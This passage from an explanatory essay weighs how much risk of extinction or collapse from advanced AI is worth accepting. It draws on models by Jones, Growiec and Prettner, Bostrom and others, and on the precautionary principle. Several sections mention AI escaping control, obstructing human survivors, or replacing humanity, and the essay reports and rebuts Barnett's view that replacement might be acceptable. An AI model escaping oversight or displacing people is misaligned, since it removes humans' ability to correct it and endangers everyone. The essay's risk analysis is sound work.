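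A premium of 10 or 100 suits someone who gives future people some weight but is unsure how much, though neither figure follows from any theory. Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives as fully as present ones would mean a premium of 1.25 million, and treating extinction as an infinite loss would reduce the break-even risk to zero. On a strict person-affecting view, lost generations would add no premium.

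That premium should be smaller for a collapse from which people might recover. Suppose a collapse kills 90% of humanity, or 7.2 billion people, and there is a 10% chance that the survivors never rebuild. With a premium of 100 for extinction, the lost future counts as 792 billion deaths, on top of the 8 billion actual ones. A 10% chance of losing that future adds 79.2 billion to the 7.2 billion killed, so the collapse counts as 86.4 billion deaths, 12 times the actual number. If recovery were certain, the premium for lost generations would disappear. If an AI system kept obstructing the survivors, as it might after a loss of control, the premium would be much higher than 12.

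Preparing for recovery can therefore make a risk more acceptable even if it prevents no deaths in the collapse itself. If stores of seeds and spare parts for power grids halved the chance of never rebuilding, the total would fall to 46.8 billion. The annual break-even risk for the system that saves 40,000 lives a year would rise from about 5 to 9 in 10 million.

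## What risk of collapse would a cost-benefit calculation accept?

The calculations so far compare lives saved with lives put at risk, but supporters of AI also expect it to make people much richer. A full cost-benefit calculation has to measure wealth, longer lives and the risk of extinction in the same units. In the best-known attempt, a 2023 paper, the Stanford economist Jones considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but might kill everyone. He finds that the highest risk worth taking ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, depending mostly on how much people gain from extra wealth and whether AI also helps them live longer.

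### What extra money is worth

A second car usually adds less to someone's life than the first. Economists describe this with a curve for utility, their measure of how well a person's life is going. Utility rises with consumption (what a person spends on goods and services), but the curve gets flatter as people grow richer. The Greek letter gamma (γ) sets how quickly it flattens. In Jones's model,

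utility = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better life is than death. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c.

To choose ū, Jones starts from the usual American figure of $10 million for preventing one death. For a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. An average American's utility today is therefore 6 for any value of γ.

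| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 | Utility if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, while death would take away all of its value, so the gamble is worth taking only if the risk of death is small.

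### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler of two models in the paper, people choose how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything, so people should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

This ratio is 6 today and rises as people get richer. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time consumption is 55 times as high as today and the total risk of extinction is about 1 in 3. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time consumption is 57% higher than today and the total risk is 4%.

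If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at a ratio of 5. They are already past that ratio, so they should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. One percentage point of yearly risk is therefore the difference between using the AI for 40 years and never using it, and Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

The answer also depends on who is choosing. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones explains that poorer countries may be more willing to gamble because extra money matters more to them. If γ is 2, the average American should refuse to run the AI at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, but someone who consumes half as much would want to run it for more than five years, with a 10% total risk. Both would face the same extinction, so at most one of them can have the outcome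 they prefer.

This model also exaggerates the case for AI, because it assumes the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. *The AI Dilemma*, a post that extends the paper, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With a yearly risk of 1% and γ just above 1, the optimal running time for the AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

### The highest one-time risk worth taking

The paper's other model includes ordinary growth from the start. People either adopt the AI for good or never use it, and the whole risk comes at the moment they adopt it. If everyone dies, the future is worth zero. Adopting the AI is therefore worthwhile if

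(1 − risk) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

where U is the total value of the future, assuming that people survive. The highest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is

cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

To calculate U, Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and gives each year 2% less weight than the year before. Half of this reduction comes from discounting later benefits, after an allowance for births. The other half reflects the 1% of people who die each year.

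If γ is 2, U is 325 without the AI and about 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. U would be only 350 even if everyone had unlimited wealth from the first day. Ordinary growth therefore achieves most of what wealth can, which leaves little for AI to add.

The table shows the cutoffs for faster growth and for an economic singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Each scenario also has a version in which AI halves the death rate.

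| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth isn't worth even a 3% risk of extinction if γ is 3, but it is worth any risk short of certain death if γ is 1 or less. Jones finds the latter conclusion "unappealing" and notes that many economists work with values above 1.

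### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. If γ is 3, the cutoff for 10% growth then rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as existential risk. Someone with a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes this year and a 0.5% chance of dying in an extinction has about a 1.5% chance of dying, and only the total matters to their survival. Extra years of life also don't lose value the way extra money does as people get richer.

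This also explains why the cutoffs with longer lives are all at least 25%. With half the death rate, the weight of future years falls by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing that future exactly cancels the gain, because three quarters of four thirds is one. Extra wealth raises the cutoff above 25%, but only by a few percentage points if γ is 2 or 3.

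By the same reasoning, the system that prevents 10 million cancer deaths a year breaks even at an annual risk of 1 in 800, because it lowers the average person's yearly risk of dying by that amount. But if people faced the danger only once and kept the cure for ever, the cutoff would be about 6.5% with γ at 2, even without faster growth. Jones's cutoffs are therefore far too high if every new AI model brings a new risk.

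People who care more about future generations would accept less risk if AI brought only wealth. When Jones discounts the future much less, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, both cutoffs are about 91% at this lower discount rate. With so little discounting, halving the death rate makes the future about 11 times as valuable, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is about as good as a future without AI.

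Part of that gain comes from a growing population, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. Jones shows that endless growth is not essential with another example, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, and nobody discounts the future. The future's value then doubles, so a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%.

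That result assumes that people will never live longer unless they take this gamble. Suppose humanity will last another 10,000 years, and ordinary medicine would double lifespans 300 years later than AI. AI then adds only 300 years of doubled lifespans, so the cutoff falls from 50% to 1.5%. Caring about the distant future is a reason to accept a large risk only if there is no safer way to get the same benefit, even centuries later.

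### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect explosive growth only if AI also takes over the most important decisions, because human decision-makers would be too slow. The handover that brings the biggest benefit would also leave people unable to correct an AI whose goals conflict with their survival.

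In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. A planner acting for all humanity would then accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. This limit rises to about 45% if γ is 1 and falls to about 1 in 87,000 if γ is 2. Jones's cutoff with γ at 2 is 4.9%, thousands of times higher, even though AI brings much slower growth in his model.

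Most of the difference comes from how much better than death Growiec and Prettner assume life is today. They set utility to zero at the subsistence level, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, rather than using the amounts people pay for safety. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If γ is 1.5, people at that level already have more than 99% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 times yearly consumption. With Jones's figure of six times yearly consumption, their formula would give a limit of about 16% instead of 0.28%.

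They point out that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because new births can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone. That could justify giving a collapse extra weight, but it would be clearer to state that weight openly than to let it depend on the subsistence level.

Their discount rate has an even stranger effect. The same planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At 3% a year, everything after that date makes up only 0.28% of the value of the future, so the planner treats losing it like a small chance of immediate extinction. Few people would equate a small chance of dying tomorrow with the certain death of all their descendants.

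Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because with 30% growth people would be back at today's consumption in about seven years. This result also depends much less on the subsistence level. With Jones's value of life, the planner would still pay about 80%.

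### What safety is worth in dollars

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much to spend on making advanced AI safer, assuming companies will build it anyway. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, spending about 5% of GDP each year could be reasonable. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

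By the same figure, an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone would have to be worth at least $100,000 to the average American, in money or health, to break even. An AI that cured most cancers might be worth that much, but a free chatbot probably isn't.

The right amount of safety spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that reducible half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

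Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

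Gilson (2026) puts one percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The simulations count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the far future. They think democratic governments can't base their policy on the far future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

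Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that governments don't spend as if survival were worth this much. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence, and that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 expected lives, at around $750,000 each. Jones values the years people have left after a decade at $7.5 million per person. If his main case used Chevalier's lower figure, the best level of AI safety spending would be zero.

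But people may value survival more than the low spending suggests. In a survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Spending may be low because voters find tiny risks hard to judge and each country can leave the expense to others. AI safety has the same free-rider problem, since a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects countries that don't pay.

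### How fragile the answers are

The table compares three of the cutoffs with estimates of the risk from AI. The comparison is rough because some estimates include disempowerment and they don't all cover the same period.

| Estimated risk | Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% | Jones's cutoff of 4.9% (γ = 2, faster growth only) | Jones's cutoff of 29% (γ = 2, half the death rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
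| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | Too high | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 5% (median AI researcher in 2023) | Too high | Too high | Acceptable |
| 16.2% (mean in the same survey) | Too high | Too high | Acceptable |
| 50% (Geoffrey Irving) | Too high | Too high | Too high |

The median researcher's estimate differs from the middle cutoff by a tenth of a percentage point. No survey is accurate enough to support a conclusion based on such a small difference.

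There is no agreed value for γ either. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* estimates a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8 from evidence on how the value people place on their lives rises with income. With γ in that range, permanent 10% growth would be infinitely valuable in Jones's model, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner cite other studies in support of values above 1.

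Such evidence comes from people at today's incomes, but the models require estimates of well-being at fifty times those incomes. The ceiling on utility may also rise. *‘The AI Dilemma’* notes that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, including medicines. If AI keeps inventing such things, a curve that flattens at 7 may underestimate the benefits.

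Jones gives death a value of zero, but this choice doesn't affect the result, because only the gap between the values of life and death matters. The assumption that the bad outcome is always death is more questionable. With γ at 2, the cutoff for faster growth would fall from 4.9% to 2.5% if people survived but their lives were as bad as ordinary lives are good. It would rise to 9.3% if they survived with a future half as good as the one without AI. Such a future could be one in which people stay rich but no longer decide anything important.

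*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones's papers for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, will harm people. This objection is easier to answer, because anyone who doubts the assumption can put a lower risk into the formula.

A bigger gap in the 2023 paper is that its model includes no way to make the AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it might be better to invest in safety or wait, and says calculations like these apply once the risk can't fall any further. So a risk below the cutoff may still not be worth taking. If γ is 2 and the risk is 4%, adopting the AI is better than never having it, but going ahead would be foolish if a cheap safety measure could first cut the risk to 1%.

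Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether growth and survival conflict. Richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, and faster progress can shorten the time they spend at a dangerous stage of technology. This argument is strongest when the danger builds up with every year spent at that stage. When the danger comes from developing something new, as with the one-time risk in Jones's model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress could raise or lower the total risk.

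### What the calculation is good for

Jones aims to show what the answer depends on and doesn't present any of these cutoffs as the right one. Lashkari praises the work for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data. This is a good defence against the complaint that the inputs are guesses, because people who decide without a model are guessing too, and their mistakes are harder to find. But it doesn't justify picking 29% from the table and calling it a safe limit.

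Analysts can also report the danger and the benefits separately. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares ways to slow down AI development in a scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control of AI. Doing safety research first lowers this risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan can report these numbers without choosing a value for γ, but somebody still has to decide whether 8% is low enough. By Jones's cutoffs with γ at 2, 8% would be low enough if AI halved the death rate, but not if it only made people richer.

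Forecasts of enormous wealth therefore matter less than they seem to, unless γ is close to 1 or below it. The cutoff depends more on how far AI would lower death rates beyond what medicine would achieve anyway. Jones assumes that without AI the death rate stays at 1% forever. If existing tools and ordinary research lowered it to 0.75%, the 29% cutoff would fall to about 18%. If they lowered it to 0.5%, as far as AI would, the cutoff would fall to about 4%, because the riskier AI would then offer only extra wealth.

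## How does the answer change when people die during a delay?

Jones's cutoffs apply to a choice between adopting a risky AI and never having it. A third option is to wait while researchers make the AI safer, but some people it could have saved would die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how long such a wait would be worthwhile. The paper mostly favours moving fast, which shocked some readers because Bostrom had spent decades warning about human extinction.

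### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI companies often do. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months, although the risk on any one day is small. The operation might kill him immediately, or it might give him many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position. He replies to the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is just as true, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually.

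The paper takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only people who already exist, and it measures their gains and losses in years of life. On average, they can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People could then expect about 1,400 more years. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

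(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which allows x to be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more instead of 40, the limit would be about 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had never offered 97% as an acceptable risk. The calculation shows only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and it leaves out fairness and most people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He added that killing people at random might be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology progress. This is a fair reply about the 97%, but a weaker version of the objection remains,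 because even in the paper's more cautious models the best time to launch can come while the risk is still about 20%.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's timing model becomes simpler if a successful launch ends all deaths. Let p be the current risk of catastrophe, r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and m the yearly death rate. Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of r × p. It also means that people die at a rate of m, but they miss out on something only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

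r × p > m × (1 − p), or p > m / (m + r)

Bostrom sets m at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average. If r is 25%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to 2.5 ÷ 27.5, or about 9%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 7 years. About 16% of people die during the wait, but a person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50% to 77%.

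The next table shows how the answer changes with the rate of safety progress, r. The rates are continuous, so an r of 25% lowers the risk by 22% over a year, and an r of 100% lowers it by 63%.

| Rate at which the risk falls (r) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None |
| 5% | 33% | 8 years |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 25% | 9% | 7 years |
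| 100% | 2.4% | 3 years |

The wait is longest when safety research progresses moderately slowly. When progress is faster, researchers finish most of the work sooner, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves too little. The first row is the hardest to accept, because it means launching immediately at a 50% risk of killing everyone because safety research is making no progress. Someone in that position would have a strong reason to look for better research before launching.

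The best delay also depends on how much a successful launch would achieve. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the best time to launch (with r at 25%) would be when the risk had fallen to 3%, instead of 9%. Starting from a 50% risk, that would take about 11 years.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table gives the best delay at each step if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

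| What the model includes | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| + 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| + life twice as good after a successful launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| + caution about gambling with one's life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A 3% discount rate reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. In a choice between now and never, the highest risk worth taking therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

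This weakens a common complaint about the paper, that 1,400 is arbitrary and could just as well have been a million. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that he picked it somewhat arbitrarily, but with a 3% discount rate, even an endless life would raise the 44% by only about one percentage point.

If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the limit goes back up to 72% and the best delays get shorter. Making that life a thousand times better would not shorten them much further. Once the benefit is large enough, the best delay depends mainly on people's chance of surviving to enjoy it, and a short wait for a safer launch can improve that chance.

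Caution makes the delays longer again. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before, using a rate taken from studies in health economics. The people in his model would accept the toss only if winning gave them about two and a half times their remaining years, so someone with 40 years left would need the chance to live about another 100. Many real people are probably more cautious than that. On its own, the caution in the model lowers the original 97% only to 93%.

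### Hurry, then pause

These delays are based on steady safety progress, but Bostrom expects the most progress soon after developers build a superintelligence, before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the real system under restrictions and use its own abilities to make it safer. He calls this a "safety windfall".

In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Research lowers the risk by 5% a year until the system exists, which brings it to 39%. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for three or four months and by 25% over the following year, reaching about 20%. After that, it falls by 5% a year. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the fast progress ends.

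If developers could also shorten the five years before the system exists, the best plan would be to skip them and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%, but success would come five years earlier. Bostrom's phrase for this advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

The advice depends heavily on a windfall that nobody has observed. Skipping the early years might also make the windfall smaller, because researchers would have had less time to develop methods to apply to the finished system. If so, hurrying would add more than six percentage points of risk.

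In another version of the model, the system's danger is uncertain, and researchers test it repeatedly. Riskier systems are more likely to fail. Developers then do best to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it fails, rather than choose a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

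Better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines learning that treatments developed without superintelligence will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years might then do people no more harm than waiting 10 years does now. In the simplified model, if m fell from 2.5% to 0.25%, it would be right to launch once the risk had fallen to 1% instead of 9%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be 16 years instead of 7.

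A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper estimates the pace of safety research in great detail but doesn't consider how likely such a medical breakthrough is. This is a good criticism, because existing AI tools and ordinary research are already saving lives, and the more they achieve, the longer it makes sense to wait for a safer superintelligence.

Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early to help and leave people unwilling to pause again. Development might move to less careful countries, or to military projects that the pause exempts. Computers would keep improving, so AI could leap ahead when the pause ended. He thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Such a pause would also be short,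 since he puts the current lead at a few months.

### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of humanity. Suppose a successful launch would end all these deaths, and only people alive today count. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. At a 50% risk of extinction, that is 0.4 points. If the AI would end only cancer deaths, about 10 million a year, the 0.8 points in this calculation would fall to about 0.125.

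The world's death rate of 0.8% is less than a third of the 2.5% in Bostrom's models. His figure gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time. The world's population is fairly young, so the death rate of people now alive is low at first and rises as they age. For a delay of a few years, 0.8% is the better number, and using 2.5% makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it is. With m at 0.8% and r at 25%, the right time to launch would be when the risk has fallen to about 3%, and the fall from 50% would take about 11 years instead of 7.

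### People who don't exist yet

Counting future people changes the answer far more than any correction to the death rate. "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2003 paper, took the impersonal view. He now summarises it as showing that even very long delays to technology can be best if they lower existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, compared with about 15 months if only present people count.

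Most people's values probably lie between these extremes. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt Bostrom's simplest timing model to see what would happen if people cared a little about later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for present people is 8 months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for future people, leaving 1,008, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

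Another commenter pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had made a potion with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing them all. By the original calculation, people should have let him use it, and if they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. Real alchemists had no such potion, whereas superintelligence might defeat ageing. But the example shows how large a risk of extinction the calculation can justify when it gives no weight to later generations.

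In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's decision to leave out future people infuriating. He argues that it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then answer objections by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom says he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible and complex one. Philosophers often study one consideration at a time, and reasonably so, but the surgery comparison works only for someone who ignores future people, because a patient's death in surgery does not prevent everyone else's descendants from existing.

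Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1%. This is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that they would accept 20%. Bostrom acknowledges that old people may want a slower launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this is roughly offset by younger people who may want a faster one for their parents. This argument leaves out anyone who cares about grandchildren not yet born. Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent, which concerns people's rights more than timing.

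### Who would get the extra years?

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing and that everyone would get the treatment. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted the second assumption, since rich people or rich countries might keep the treatment for themselves. If only one person in ten got it, people would live another 176 years on average, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 77%. The interests of the two groups would conflict, because the other nine would face the same risk of death for no extra years. Interests also differ by age and health, since the old and the ill are the most likely to die during a delay.

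The calculation is the same if everyone would get the treatment but it has only a one-in-ten chance of working. A limit of 77% is very high for a benefit that doubtful. As in Pascal's mugging, the reward is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs almost anything. Discounting removes much of this effect. At a 3% discount rate, reducing the chance of defeating ageing to one in ten lowers the limit from 44% to about 7%.

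### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that even the impersonal view gives little support for delay. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation on Earth, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation, with lives as valuable as ours. To justify delay, anyone who wants to maximise well-being, whoever enjoys it, would need evidence that those lives would be worth less. Barnett thinks most supporters of delay have no such evidence and simply want the human species to survive.

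He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But if those people are the ones who matter, the years they would lose waiting for better medicine matter too. He accepts that delay would make sense for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but he thinks faster progress is the better choice for someone who puts the risk below about 15%.

Barnett is right that the impersonal view does not automatically favour humans. But nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, and if they were not, replacing humanity could destroy almost everything of value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as ours and a 50% chance that it would be worth nothing. The expected loss from human extinction would then be half as large, so a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of 5 million years instead of 10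 million. Barnett could reply that AI lives may just as easily be worth more than ours, but that is also a reason to find out before taking the risk, since replacing humanity could not be undone.

His argument about present people depends on his doubt that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk of extinction by more than a tiny amount. Suppose the risk is 10% and about 4% of people would die during a five-year pause for safety research. The pause is worthwhile for present people if it lowers the risk to about 6% or less. No one has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, so this disagreement is hard to settle.

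### When adoption can't be undone

Economists have long argued that people should be slower to make a choice they cannot reverse, because they may learn by waiting whether it is a mistake. This can be a reason to delay even a project whose expected benefits exceed its costs.

Suppose the system that prevents 10 million cancer deaths a year has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill everyone, and nobody can switch it off once it is in use. The expected loss is 80 million lives, while over 20 years the system would save almost 200 million, so adopting it is better than never having it. But if a one-year test would reveal the flaw, waiting would mean about 10 million more cancer deaths and avoid an expected loss of 80 million lives. Waiting would still be better if the test took seven years. If people could detect the flaw and switch the system off in time, they could start using it today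 and test it as they went.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled a similar problem, in which a new technology speeds up growth in many industries but may turn out to be dangerous, and some industries that adopt it may be unable to go back. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as people learn more about the danger. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

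This approach fits the gradual route to collapse well. A country could let AI run a few hospitals or power stations and keep the others able to work without it. The approach helps less with a superintelligence that could escape from a single laboratory, because even a small first step might be irreversible.

Waiting has surprisingly little value in Bostrom's original calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence has a fatal flaw that nobody can repair, and a perfect test would take a year. Launching immediately gives people an average of 1,260 more years of life. Waiting for the test, with an annual death rate of 0.8%, gives them about 1,255. Waiting comes out worse, even though the test would save everyone from a one-in-ten risk of death, because 40 more years of ordinary life are worth so little next to the 1,400 years that follow a successful launch. Waiting looks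 much better if researchers can repair the flaws the test finds, or if people place more value on the lives they already have than the calculation includes.

### Would a halted field restart?

So far, every delay has ended with a launch. In a November 2026 dispute, wolajacy feared that a pause would become permanent, while Katja Grace expected development to restart eventually. Bostrom lists a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban among the things that could go wrong.

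The results below, from the simplified model, show how likely a permanent halt would have to be for a pause to be a mistake. They assume that m is 2.5%, r is 25%, and a permanent halt counts as a complete loss.

| Starting risk | Best pause | Chance of living to a successful launch, without and with the pause | Pause is worthwhile if the chance of a permanent halt is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months | 90.00% and 90.05% | About 0.05% |
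| 20% | 3 years | 80% and 84% | 5% |
| 50% | 7 years | 50% and 77% | 35% |

wolajacy's worry is therefore a strong objection to pausing when the risk is low. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% would have to believe that a permanent halt is more likely than one in three before rejecting the pause.

Grace's reply is more convincing on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting one. If development paused for a century, humanity would lose very little of a future that might last a billion years. But almost everyone alive today would die before it resumed, so for them the pause would be nearly as bad as a permanent halt.

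## Should any risk of irreversible collapse be ruled out?

In every calculation so far, a large enough benefit justifies some risk of extinction. The precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry", is a different approach to such threats, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares a weak and a strong version. Governments adopted the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. At the Wingspread conference of 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further with the strong version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

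*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes the best-known case for ruling out some risks altogether. Its main example is genetically modified crops, but the reasoning applies to any technology whose failure could spread everywhere.

### Harm and ruin

Taleb and colleagues distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads and can't be undone. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the first kind, because people can recover and learn from their mistakes. The second kind is ruin, like a gambler losing everything and being unable to keep playing. They would forbid any action that might cause ruin on a global scale until the people who want to take it prove with scientific near-certainty that it is safe.

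The same technology can call for either ordinary risk management or precaution. On this view, a few nuclear reactors call for ordinary risk management because an accident would stay regional, but very large numbers of reactors would call for precaution. By this reasoning, most medical AI would need only cost-benefit analysis.

| AI system | Could its failure spread everywhere? | Could people recover? | Approach |
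|---|---|---|---|
| ECG alarm in one hospital | No | Yes | Cost-benefit analysis |
| One diagnostic model in every hospital | Yes | Probably, if staff can work without it | Cost-benefit analysis, plus backups |
| Model that helps people design pathogens | Yes | Perhaps not | Precaution |
| Superintelligence that might escape control | Yes | Probably not | Precaution |

Taleb and colleagues also recommend putting barriers into connected systems so that failures stay local, which is another reason for hospitals to use several separately built models.

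### Small risks add up

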